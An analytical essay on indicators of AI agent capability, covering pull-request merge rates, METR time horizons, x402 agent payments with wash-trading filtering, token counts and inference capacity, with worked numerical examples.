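In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), Watanabe and colleagues studied 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code in 157 projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, compared with 91.0% of similar pull requests made by people. Just under 55% of the merged Claude Code requests needed no further changes. Together, these shares imply that maintainers accepted 46% of all the Claude Code requests exactly as delivered, which is a stricter measure of completion. A larger study, *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering* (2025), collected about 456,000 pull requests by five coding agents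 and also found that maintainers accepted agents' work less often than people's.

Developers choose which of an agent's attempts to submit, so a developer who discards three bad attempts and submits the fourth adds one success to the record and no failures. METR removed this choice by asking maintainers to review agents' solutions to SWE-bench, a set of real software problems with automated tests. Maintainers would have rejected around half of the solutions that passed the tests. The agents couldn't revise their work after comments, as human contributors normally do, so this figure probably overestimates how often their work is unusable.

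Merged code can also turn out to be a mistake, so it matters what happens to it later. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed more than 200,000 pieces of code in 201 projects. Developers later modified agents' lines less often than people's, by about 16 percentage points, which is evidence that maintainers do not soon throw away most of the code agents produce. But modifications to agents' code were slightly more likely to be bug fixes (26.3%, against 23.0% for human code). A low modification rate is also ambiguous, because developers may leave code alone when nobody uses or understands it.

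Merge records are a timely indicator because they appear within hours, and they cover a very large number of jobs. They cover little work outside software, and they miss much of the work within it because most commercial code is private and developers can submit an agent's work under their own names.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon turns results on many tasks into one length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Skilled people attempt each task, mostly in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and METR usually takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's length. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, which can be written as

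*P* / (1 − *P*) = (*h* / *t*)^*b*,

where *P* is the probability of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls with length. When *t* equals *h*, the odds are even. If *h* is 27 hours and *b* is 0.86, success reaches 80% only on tasks of 5.4 hours or less.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent runs, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. It also averages over large differences between tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so an employee who knows the code might finish a two-hour task much faster.

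*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's November figures of time horizons up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure is for tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation, public models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested, but they did worse where success depends on judgment. METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

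METR needed harder tasks because its earlier set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

The estimated growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Accounting for people's failed attempts, however, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

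Multiplying the time a task takes people by a given factor doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

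### Why the task length can look longer in real use

Appel and colleagues made a similar estimate from ordinary use of Claude in November 2025. Claude's success rate fell to 50% on tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours when requests came through the API, and about 19 hours in conversations on Claude.ai. METR's horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's leading models in that period, was about 2 hours.

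Much of the difference could come from which tasks people choose. Imagine 60 possible tasks of each length, and users who have learned to recognise four out of five of the tasks that the agent can't do:

| Time a person needs | Tasks the agent can finish | Success in a test of all 60 | Hopeless tasks users still bring | Success in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 30 | 50% | 6 of 30 | 83% |
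| 10 hours | 20 | 33% | 8 of 40 | 71% |
| 25 hours | 10 | 17% | 10 of 50 | 50% |

The same agent has a horizon of 5 hours in the test and 25 hours in real use. If users get better at recognising what the agent can do, the real-use figure rises further without any improvement in the agent.

Help from a user during the job has a similar effect, and it could explain much of the gap between the API and Claude.ai. Suppose a job has ten steps and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time. On its own, it completes the job 35% of the time. If a user fixes half of the mistakes, each step comes out right 95% of the time and the job succeeds 60% of the time. People can correct mistakes after every reply in a chat, but an automated program that calls the API usually can't.

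The task lengths estimated from real use are also very sensitive to grading errors. Through the API, success fell only from about 60% on tasks under an hour to about 45% on tasks of five hours or more. If success falls 4 percentage points each time task length doubles, a grader that overstates success by 8 points makes the estimated length four times too long. Claude both graded the tasks and estimated how long people would need, so the result depends on two of its own estimates.

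Other records of real work show much shorter task lengths. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with OpenAI's and Google's data on work inside the two companies. For 80% success, the extrapolation to September gave a task length of 26.7 hours. Naam calculated that this was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies task lengths of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

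Part of that gap comes from the extrapolation. METR's 27-hour figure for November was for 50% success, and the same models' 80% horizon must be shorter. If it was about 5.4 hours, as in the example above, it was still 27 times OpenAI's internal figure. Researchers inside an AI company may also give agents unusually hard or ill-defined problems, some of which may have no solution, and this selection shortens the task length measured in real use. Users who avoid hopeless tasks lengthen it.

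Outside software, a single task length may not describe AI capability at all. The Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index doesn't fall as projects take people longer. Models can produce in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet they fail at jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music. An insurer or a design studio therefore can't tell from METR's 27-hour figure which of its own jobs an agent could finish.

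### Which records involve several agents?

Few of these records would show ecosystem-wide capability even if it were already large. METR's time horizons and Epoch's scores describe individual models with tools. METR also excludes work that people could easily divide, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. This exclusion is reasonable for measuring how well one agent sustains a long piece of work, but dividing work is one of the most obvious things a network of agents could do well.

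The clearest cases of cooperation are the worker and critic on the Remote Labor Index and the agents in the second phase of Project Vend. In each case, a single organisation set up the group and chose its members' roles. These results lack a single-agent baseline, though running the worker alone with the same budget would be an easy way to measure the critic's contribution. A pull request normally names one agent at most, even if others planned, tested or reviewed the change.

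Like usage records, none of these tracks a job that passes between agents with different owners. For example, a landlord might pay an agent $200 for a floor plan, and that agent might pay another company's agent to draw the bathroom.

### What a register of completed jobs would contain

An open register could connect the two payments. For the landlord's floor plan, it would need:

- the brief, price and deadline, which the seller enters before work begins;
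- every agent that took part, with its owner, its model and its share of the work;
- the time people spent on the job, including repairs by the landlord;
- the name of whoever accepted or rejected the plan, and any connection that person has with the seller;
- later refunds, corrections and disputes, over a fixed period such as 90 days.

Entering jobs in the register before they start matters most, because failed jobs might otherwise go uncounted. Medical researchers register trials in advance for the same reason. Suppose agents start 100 jobs, abandon 60, deliver 40 and get 30 accepted. A register that lists only deliveries would show a completion rate of 75%, when the true rate is 30%.

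A seller could also fill the register with sham jobs for its own subsidiaries. Auditors could reduce this by checking identities and having professionals judge a random sample of the work, as the Remote Labor Index does. Clients would rarely want to publish their briefs, so the public entry might contain only the type of work, a price range and the outcome, while auditors could see the rest.

Freelance marketplaces already record briefs, prices, acceptances and refunds, and code-hosting sites publish submissions, merges and reversals. Neither reliably records which agents did the work or how long people spent fixing it. Adding those two facts to existing records would be much cheaper than building a new register, though freelancers who quietly use agents would have a reason not to report it.

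## What do payments between agents measure?

An AI agent might sell a landlord a floor plan for $200 and pay another company's agent $20 to draw the bathroom. The $20 payment is evidence that the job passed between agents with different owners. If the payment is made on a public blockchain, a ledger that anyone can read, the ledger also records the amount, the two accounts and the time to within a few seconds. Researchers can count such payments without waiting for an AI company to publish anything.

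A payment should also be harder to fake than a request or a download when the payer gives something up, but often the payer gets the money back and someone else covers the fee. Such payments are a large part of why published estimates of agent payments differ so much.

### How an x402 payment works

Most of the research concerns x402, a payment protocol that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. Levine, in *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, gives the example of Firecrawl, which charges one cent per query to extract data from websites. A purchase goes roughly like this:

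1. The agent's software requests the data from the seller's server.
2. The server replies with the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", along with the price and the account to pay.
3. The agent signs an authorisation for one cent and repeats the request with the authorisation attached.
4. A facilitator, a company that processes x402 payments, checks the signature, submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network fee.
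5. The server sends the data.

The completed transfer in step 4 is a settlement. The money is nearly always USDC, a stablecoin (a digital token that its issuer keeps worth one dollar). Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* explains that web engineers reserved code 402 in 1997, but fixed card fees made purchases of a few cents uneconomic, so websites came to rely on advertising.

Rivals to x402 include Google's AP2, OpenAI and Stripe's ACP, Stripe and Tempo's MPP, and the card industry's Trusted Agent Protocol. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, reports that x402 is more widely adopted than AP2, ACP or MPP, and is the only one of the four whose full volume is visible on public ledgers. An agent that books a flight for someone will usually pay by card, and Visa notes that such payments look much like ordinary online shopping.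 The public data therefore mostly cover software that buys small services from other software.

### Why one count rises while another falls

In October 2026, *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported a count by the analytics company Chainalysis of x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed. The cumulative total was only about 1,500 in mid-2025, but it had passed 138 million by the third quarter of 2026. A month earlier, *Is there an agentic payments bubble?* (Adams, 2026), in American Banker, had reported that x402 volume was down 93% in 2026.

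Both can be right, because a cumulative count never falls. The most detailed monthly figures come from Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, who counted settlements on Base from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026:

| Period | Accounts that paid | Payments per account | Payments | Cumulative payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 175,234 | 23 | 4.0 million | 4.1 million |
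| November 2025 | 118,764 | 541 | 64.3 million | 68.4 million |
| December 2025 | 46,791 | 920 | 43.0 million | 111.4 million |
| January 2026 | 14,581 | 832 | 12.1 million | 123.5 million |
| 1 February to 23 June 2026 | – | – | 13.2 million | 136.7 million |

More than four fifths of the payments had happened by the end of 2025. The daily average fell from 2.1 million in November 2025 to about 145,500 in the first half of 2026, while the cumulative total kept rising. The number of paying accounts fell by more than 90% between October and January, so even November's high volume came from fewer accounts, each paying far more often.

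That drop in the daily average is also 93%, but it starts in November, whereas Adams's figure is for 2026. Adams's "volume" probably means dollars, because the number of payments was rising again by late summer. In the week of 17 August there were 8.7 million x402 transfers, up from under 1 million in March and the most in any week of the year so far, according to the newsletter Cryptopolitan (2026). Together they were worth $367,950, or about 4 cents each.

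Chainalysis must also use a different counting rule from Ling and colleagues. *Coinbase's x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) gives the Chainalysis total at the end of September as about 138.5 million. If both counts followed the same rule, Base would have had fewer than 2 million payments in the 14 weeks after Ling and colleagues stopped counting. But *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (Bitquery, 2026) describes a single Base account that sent 13.2 million payments in 52 days from mid-July. Bitquery, a data company, counts every signed USDC authorisation, whether or not a known x402 facilitator processed it.

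The choice of rule affects the dollar totals much more than the counts:

| Source | What it includes | Period | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Every signed USDC authorisation on Base | 280 days to 23 June 2026 | 140.3 million | $772.1 million |
| Ling and colleagues | Only those that a listed x402 facilitator processed | Same | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Hodge | Known facilitators on Base, Solana and Polygon | May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
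| Visa | x402 payments, minus identified wash trades and tests | May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
| Bitquery | Every signed USDC authorisation on five blockchains | August 2026 | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion |

In the first two rows, leaving out 2.5% of the payments removes 94% of the money. Businesses use the same kind of signed authorisation for large transfers unrelated to x402. In August, 88% of the money in Bitquery's count went through one contract that moves USDC between blockchains. Without that contract, the month's total was $317 million.

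Researchers who start from lists of known facilitators roughly agree on the total. Ling and colleagues found $53.1 million, including a rougher count of $9.0 million on the Solana blockchain, and Hodge found $52.7 million. Estimates differ more when analysts have to decide which payments are genuine. Levine compared three estimates for the same 30 days. Bloomberg had reported $24 million, using figures from the protocol's own website. Ledger data showed about $3 million, and filtering out wash trades, in which someone trades with themselves to inflate activity, reduced that to $1.6 million. Levine works for a16z crypto, which invests in the industry, and has little reason to understate the figure.

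Classifying payments by label can hide those that an account makes to itself. Dune's *Agentic payments*, the documentation for a widely available dataset, assigns payments between agents to business-to-business commerce with "high" confidence because of the protocol they use. A payment from an account to itself would get the same label unless a later step removed it.

### Payments that come back to the payer

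Investigators looking for wash trading usually watch for accounts that make payments at regular intervals, day and night, in identical round amounts and with money from a shared source. Honest agents do all of these things too. A price-monitoring agent might pay a tenth of a cent every minute all year, and a company that supplies wallets (blockchain accounts) to its customers' agents may top them all up from one treasury.

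Ling and colleagues therefore look at where the money ends up. Suppose a treasury puts $50 into each of 100 wallets, and the wallets spend it all at a single seller, one cent at a time. The ledger records 500,000 payments. If the seller keeps the $5,000 or spends it elsewhere, the payments could be a company buying data. If the seller sends the $5,000 back to the treasury, no one outside the group has earned anything, and the treasury can use the same money to generate another 500,000 payments the next day.

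To apply this test, they followed three kinds of transfer: x402 payments, the deposits that funded the payers, and the transfers that sellers made afterwards. They grouped accounts into clusters if the same funder had supplied them and dealt with hardly anyone else, or if their addresses shared a pattern too unlikely to be chance. Exchanges and other services that fund thousands of unrelated customers did not count as a link. They then sorted each payment into one of three groups:

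- **Fictitious:** the payer and recipient are the same account, or they belong to a closed cluster that no money leaves.
- **Internal:** the payer and recipient belong to the same cluster, but some money does leave it.
- **Unattributed:** the recipient is outside the payer's cluster, or the payer belongs to no known cluster.

| Group | Share of payments | Share of value | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
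| Fictitious | 21.20% | 54.08% | $23.9 million |
| Internal | 63.78% | 16.82% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed | 15.02% | 29.09% | $12.8 million |

Nearly all the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves 27.1 million times in November 2025. The wallets began on 13 November, when daily payments jumped by almost 2 million, and stopped within two seconds of one another on 28 November. On Base, these payments could have triggered the automatic slowdown that Tomašev and colleagues suggested for sudden rises in transactions, even though the wallets bought nothing.

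The largest internal cluster had 337 wallets, each of which started with $40 or $50. They made 31.6 million payments to one account, which received $415,765 and returned 98% of it to the original funder. Only $6,917 wasn't returned, which is less than $1 for every 4,500 payments.

Internal payments can be legitimate. A company that holds wallets for its customers, for example, might move money between them as bookkeeping for real purchases. Ling and colleagues make no claim about intent, and argue only that such payments can't count as trade between independent parties, just as a card processor's internal ledger entries don't count as sales. Their grouping is fairly robust. The three largest internal clusters account for 80% of the payments in that group, and each shows signs of being internal beyond shared funding. If every cluster without such additional signs consisted of independent parties,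 fictitious and internal payments would fall from 85% to 72% of all payments.

Genuine demand is much harder to estimate. Ling and colleagues put its upper limit at $20.3 million, the value of all payments they can't prove fictitious. Their lower figure, less than a hundredth of that, is $187,861, the part of the unattributed money that reached a service in Coinbase's public catalogue. True demand could be lower still, because a seller might secretly own a buyer with no visible link to it, or well above $187,861 if legitimate sellers operate outside the catalogue.

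Ling and colleagues tried to narrow the range with a model trained on people's judgments of 438 payers. It classified 88% of the unattributed payers as behaving like manufactured traffic. They rightly treat this result cautiously, since people may mistake a genuine automated payer for a fake one, and a model trained on their judgments would reproduce that mistake.

Time of day is a more promising clue, at least for now. Accounts that bought from services in the catalogue had a clear daily rhythm, probably because people give agents work during their waking hours. Accounts in the fictitious and internal groups were active almost evenly around the clock. If agents start to take on more work without a person prompting them, genuine purchases will also spread more evenly through the day, and the test will fail.

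### Why anyone would manufacture millions of payments

Reproducing all 136.7 million settlements would cost about $355,583 in network fees, or roughly a quarter of a cent per payment. A second estimate by Ling and colleagues, which sampled fees across the whole period, was $142,996. The facilitators pay these fees, while the operator of a cluster mostly has to supply working capital, which it gets back.

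Operators also have incentives to inflate the number of payments. Public rankings order services by completed payments, and some crypto tokens are easier to promote when activity looks high. Goodhart's law applies here because the count has become a target, and inflating it costs operators almost nothing. On 1 January 2026 Coinbase, the largest facilitator, began charging for each settlement, and the daily count fell by about 684,000. Some of the busiest clusters were shutting down within days of the change, so Ling and colleagues can't tell how much of the fall was due to the fee.

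They also looked for the causes of the other large movements. The take-off in October 2025 coincided with the launch of a speculative token that people could create by making x402 payments, and a rebound in June 2026 came from one payer and one recipient. A major new version of x402 in December had no visible effect. The series mostly reflected the activity of a handful of operators rather than agents' abilities. Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone* reports that Chainalysis had also found growth slowing in early 2026, in an earlier analysis marking the first 100 million payments.

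Chainalysis also offers evidence beyond the count. According to Grigera Naón, the median gap between a wallet's first deposit and first payment was 73 days in late 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, it was only 18 minutes. Over a year, the share of qualifying active wallets that received a further deposit within 30 days rose from roughly 71% to around 90%. Chainalysis takes this as a sign that developers now fund continuing work instead of one-off experiments. That may be true of some wallets, but a cluster that circulates its own money would produce the same pattern. In one case that Ling and colleagues traced, the money returned to its funder 16 seconds after leaving. Accounts in the fictitious and internal groups were also among the most persistent on Base. Chainalysis's figures would be more convincing if they covered only payers whose money demonstrably reaches independent sellers.

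### How much of the money comes from agents?

Even a genuine x402 payment may not come from an AI agent. A programmer can write a ten-line script that buys a weather report every morning, and its ledger entries will look the same as an agent's.

Hodge tried to separate the two in September 2026. Starting from the $52.7 million total, Hodge removed payments from accounts to themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. This left $25.6 million of likely commerce, to which Hodge applied two tests:

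- The permissive test counts a payer as a possible agent if its payments average less than a dollar and vary in size.
- The strict test also requires the pattern to last for months, and the payer must either appear in a public agent registry or buy from more than one seller.

Between 0.6% and 7.5% of the screened money passed, or about $154,000 to $1.9 million over roughly 16 months. Hodge also estimates that agents paid only $5,000 to $11,000 a month in 2026. The strict test's $154,000 fits that estimate, since it averages about $9,600 a month. The number of agents rose in spring 2026, peaked in the middle of the year and then fell.

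Hodge thinks these figures may be too low because the test requires prices to vary. The requirement rests on the assumption that an agent explores different products, while a script buys the same thing repeatedly. But many current agents may have a single purpose and use one service at a fixed price, and the test would classify them as scripts. The screening could also remove a highly specialised seller with only a few customers, which is the sort of participant that would matter in a patchwork of agents.

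Varying prices can also mislead in the other direction. The Base account that sent 13.2 million payments, about three a second, sent them all to one recipient, in 183,820 different amounts. Bitquery counts this as agent activity, but Hodge's screening for bulk flows should exclude it. On Polygon, Bitquery found another 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent from a few hundred payers to a few dozen recipients. These two patterns made up 83% of the agent payments Bitquery identified, so two reasonable definitions of an agent could give payment counts that differ by a factor of about six.

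The mix of purchases has changed for reasons that have little to do with agents' abilities. Hodge found that speculation dominated in late 2025, alongside a burst of payments to one AI analysis service. A single payment contract dominated the first half of 2026, and payments to AI services picked up again in the middle of the year through a service that routes agents' payments. Genuine spending is so small that one popular product can change the whole series.

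### Cooperation that has no price

Even if researchers could identify every genuine payment by an agent, they would miss most cooperation, because agents that work for the same company rarely pay one another. An insurer might use one agent to read photographs of a damaged car, another to estimate the repair and a third to approve the claim. Together they could replace most of a department without paying one another. There are also no payments between the agents of the Codex users who run three or more at once.

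Subscriptions also hide cooperation between companies. If the insurer pays a repair database $2,000 a month, the payment is the same whether its agents make ten lookups or ten million. If the database switched to x402 and charged one cent per lookup, 200,000 monthly lookups would produce 200,000 payments totaling the same $2,000. The ledger would show a large increase in agent commerce even though the agents were doing the same work as the month before.

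Better agents could also buy less. The agent that paid $20 for a bathroom drawing no longer needs the other agent once its own model can draw bathrooms. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that companies do work internally when this is cheaper than using the market. If the same reasoning applies to agents, the number of payments depends on whether single agents or the market's specialists are improving faster. Payments could rise because networks have become more useful or fall because individual models have, so neither change is a reliable sign of overall capability.

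What a payment shows about capability also depends on what the agent bought. Levine's examples are web data, browser sessions, images and sales leads, mostly from ordinary software services. More than 87% of the payments Chainalysis counted were under 10 cents. A hundred thousand such purchases show that programs use paid tools, but a few hundred payments of $200 for finished floor plans would be much stronger evidence of the work agents can complete.

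An x402 payment doesn't show that the work was any good. Bitquery found one partial exception on Base, a merchant checkout that holds the buyer's money until the seller collects it. In August, sellers collected 99.94% of the payments that buyers had authorised, and only 70 of about 168,500 ended in a refund. But the average purchase through the largest processor was about $35, and many of the buyers may have been people rather than agents. If the buyer is a program that never checks what it receives, a low refund rate is very little evidence of good work.

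The most relevant evidence for ecosystem-wide capability would be chains of payments, in which an agent earns money for a job and spends part of it on help from others. Ling and colleagues found almost none. Accounts divided nearly perfectly into buyers and sellers, money seldom flowed in both directions, and most pairs of the 40 largest sellers had no customers in common. They point out that an ordinary service with pay-per-use billing would produce the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't prove that any of the activity is fake. It does suggest that people mainly use x402 to buy inputs rather than to subcontract jobs. Some chains won't show up on the ledger, though. If the landlord pays for the floor plan by card and the agent pays for the bathroom through x402, the agent appears on the ledger only as a buyer.

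A more useful payment indicator might count sellers that keep attracting independent buyers. Bitquery found that fewer than 5% of Base sellers with one to nine payments in July were still trading in August, compared with 97% of those with 1,000 or more. About 1,300 sellers had at least ten payments in July, and roughly three quarters of them remained active. Bitquery didn't remove linked clusters, so some of these sellers may be receiving their own operators' money. Combining its retention figures with Ling and colleagues' clusters would give a smaller count that is harder to inflate and easy to update every month. Changes in it would also be easier to interpret than changes in total payments.

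### Markets where the organiser knows the traders

In a controlled market such as Anthropic's Project Swap, the organiser knows who the participants are and doesn't have to infer it from transfers. The organiser can also record failed offers and ask the people behind the agents what they wanted, neither of which a public ledger shows. With this information, the organiser can measure how well a group of agents trades separately from how much it trades.

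In a hypothetical market for identical second-hand bicycles, three sellers have minimum prices of $10, $30 and $50, and three buyers have maximum prices of $60, $40 and $20. A trade creates value equal to the buyer's maximum minus the seller's minimum, whatever price they agree on.

| Outcome | Trades | Number of payments | Value created |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good matching | $60 buyer with $10 seller; $40 buyer with $30 seller | 2 | $50 + $10 = $60 |
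| Poor matching | $60 buyer with $50 seller; $40 buyer with $30 seller; $20 buyer with $10 seller | 3 | $10 + $10 + $10 = $30 |

The second market has more payments than the first but creates half as much value, even though every payment is genuine and every trader is better off. Counting payments would therefore rank the two markets in the wrong order by value. An outsider who saw only the ledger couldn't tell, because it doesn't record the lowest price each seller would accept or the highest price each buyer would pay.

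The organiser could then give a single agent everyone's preferences and the same computing budget, and ask it to arrange the trades. If separate agents bargaining with one another regularly created more value than the single agent, that would be direct evidence of collective capability. The organiser could also replace one agent with a better model and see whether the whole group gained or only that agent's owner did.

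The main weakness is coverage, because the organiser chooses the goods, the budgets and who may join. Participants who know they are being watched may also behave differently from strangers online. The controlled market that Tomašev and colleagues propose would keep many of the advantages on a larger scale. But companies would have to move real business into it, and an insurer whose agents already cooperate for free inside its own systems would have little reason to do so.

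## Do token counts, web traffic and computing capacity track capability?

Every step an agent takes uses computing capacity, and most also add to a count, such as tokens at an AI provider or page requests at a website. These counts cover far more activity than payments do, including work that agents do for one another inside a single company. But an agent that keeps failing can produce as much volume as one that succeeds, or more.

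### What a token total includes

Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes. A token is often a short word or part of a longer one, and in English the average is about three quarters of a word. Input tokens are what the model reads, including instructions, files and the results of earlier tool calls. Output tokens are what it writes, usually including reasoning that the user never sees.

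Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that traffic through Google's API had reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute (about 0.5 billion a second) by October, up 40% in three months. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* cites 1.2 billion a second for all of Google's platforms, and an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that works out at around 5 billion a second for all providers. Both totals had been growing about tenfold a year. At 40% a quarter, the API's traffic would grow less than fourfold in a year, so either growth has slowed or the API is growing more slowly than the rest.

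Google's total very likely includes input tokens, which probably make up most of it. Epoch AI calculates that if a typical request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, Google's models were generating about 130 million output tokens a second. Many of those would be in the summaries at the top of search results, which people get whether or not they want them.

Agents read even more than they write, because the model takes all the earlier text as input at each step. Suppose an agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and writes another 1,000 at each step. After 20 steps it has used 310,000 tokens, of which 290,000 are input. After 40 steps it has used just over a million, more than three times as many. Providers usually store the earlier text and charge less for reusing it, but it may still count towards the total.

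Handing work to another agent also adds tokens, because the first agent's output is counted again when the second reads it. A growing network of agents would therefore raise token totals, but so would single agents working longer.

Routing services such as OpenRouter pass developers' requests to models from many companies, so they can measure usage across providers. OpenRouter counts the tokens each model handles. An IT-Online article that promotes Nvidia's hardware reports, citing OpenRouter, that programming rose from 11% to about 50% of queries. This rise is consistent with programming's shrinking share of ChatGPT requests if programmers were moving to coding agents, many of which connect through services like OpenRouter.

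The share of the world's tokens used by agents is much less clear. Epoch AI doesn't know what kinds of use make up the totals it cites. Claw Times reports figures from AI.cc, a smaller routing company in Singapore, showing that its agent-style calls grew 680% in the year to the first quarter of 2026 and made up 41% of new uses that customers set up. The 41% is a share of new projects rather than tokens, and both figures come from one company with an interest in showing growth. Johnston and colleagues' split between Codex and ChatGPT is better evidence, though it covers only OpenAI.

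### Ten times the tokens, the same ability

Suppose an insurer uses an agent to settle car claims:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims given to the agent | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of claims it is able to settle | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Average attempts per claim | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Tokens per attempt | 10,000 | 25,000 | 8,000 |
| Total tokens | 10 million | 100 million | 22.4 million |
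| Claims settled | 500 | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Tokens per settled claim | 20,000 | 100,000 | 14,000 |

In year 2 the price of a token falls by 80%, so the insurer gives the agent twice as many claims. The insurer also switches on longer reasoning, which makes no difference to the results, and a feature that retries each failed claim three times, without success, before passing it to a person. Token use rises tenfold, but the agent can settle only the same kinds of claim as before. The insurer has little reason to notice the waste, because each settled claim still costs the same.

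In year 3, a better model settles 80% of the claims with much less reasoning. Total token use falls by more than three quarters, even though the agent settles 60% more claims. Anyone who used total tokens to measure capability would have become more concerned in year 2 and less concerned in year 3.

### Tokens per accepted result

Dividing tokens by accepted results gives the right direction in this example only because the claims stay the same. Suppose the new model can also settle disputed injury claims, which no agent could do before, and the insurer gives it 100 of them at a million tokens each. The average rises from 14,000 to 72,000 tokens per settled claim, so the agent's new ability makes it look less efficient. An indicator would have to count tokens per result separately for each kind of job and record a new kind of job as a gain in itself. In the wage data in Anthropic's index,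 better-paid work generally used more tokens, which suggests that this matters in practice.

Token counts also need to be corrected for the mix of models. Epoch AI cites reports that some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day on tokens. It estimates that this would buy about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, or 25 million from Kimi K2.6, a cheaper open model. An engineer who switched from Claude to Kimi and spent the same amount would use five times as many tokens, but might get less done.

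Spending avoids some of this distortion, since people have a reason not to pay for useless tokens, but it also depends on prices. AI.cc's total tokens grew 410% while its business customers' token costs fell 67%. If the 67% is the fall in price per token, spending grew by only about 70%.

The correction for price depends heavily on the method used. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compares two methods using 21,024 posted prices. The simpler one follows each model's own price from month to month, and shows prices falling about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. It misses most of the improvement, because better models arrive at prices close to those of the models they replace. The other, a hedonic index, estimates each month's price for a given level of quality, as measured by benchmark scores, and shows prices falling about 40% a year.

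If a company's spending on AI doubled in a year, the quality-adjusted amount of AI it bought rose about 2.1-fold by the simpler method and 3.3-fold by Zhu's main estimate (uncertainty range 2.2-fold to 4.9-fold). When Zhu removed six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the estimated fall in prices became much smaller under two of the three statistical treatments. The data were also insufficient to establish that the quality-adjusted price of a *completed task* fell at all, partly because the token counts per task came from a single measurement in summer 2026.

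A more basic problem for early warning is that adjusting an index for quality with benchmark scores brings back the single-model tests that economic indicators were meant to supplement. If a network of agents became more capable while its members' scores stayed the same, the adjustment would not reflect the change. Accepted results don't have this weakness, so I would prioritize them over a better price index.

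The data are split between providers, who know the tokens, the model and the price after discounts, and customers, who know which results they accepted. Providers seldom learn whether a customer kept the result. OpenRouter can compare providers, but only for traffic that passes through it. A fixed panel of companies could report tokens, models, spending and accepted results every month for the same few kinds of job. Even then, if the landlord's design agent buys the bathroom drawing from another company's agent, the reported total will leave out the second agent's tokens, and the floor plan will seem to have taken less work than it did.

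### Capacity is a ceiling

Computing capacity limits how many agents can run at once. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined chip sales data with an index of how well each chip runs AI models, and estimated that capacity for agent workloads grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that ordinary computing capacity, measured in calculations per second, grew 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.8 reflects chips that run agents better than their raw speed suggests.

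A chip's raw speed is a poor guide because the chip often spends its time waiting for data. To write each new token, the hardware has to read the model's parameters and the stored text of every conversation in progress from memory. The parameters alone take up about 500 gigabytes for Kimi K2.6 in the form Epoch AI considered. One reading of the parameters can serve many users, but each user's conversation must be read separately, and agents' conversations are long. The index in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore accounts for memory and communication between chips.

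The 4.6-fold figure measures what the chips sold so far could do. Some are training new models, some are waiting for a data centre to open, and some may be idle. Their output also depends heavily on how companies use them. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes tests in which Nvidia's Vera Rubin system produced 48,929 tokens a second while handling 1,536 requests at once, and 804 while handling five. With only five requests, each was answered about five times as fast, but total output was about a sixtieth as large.

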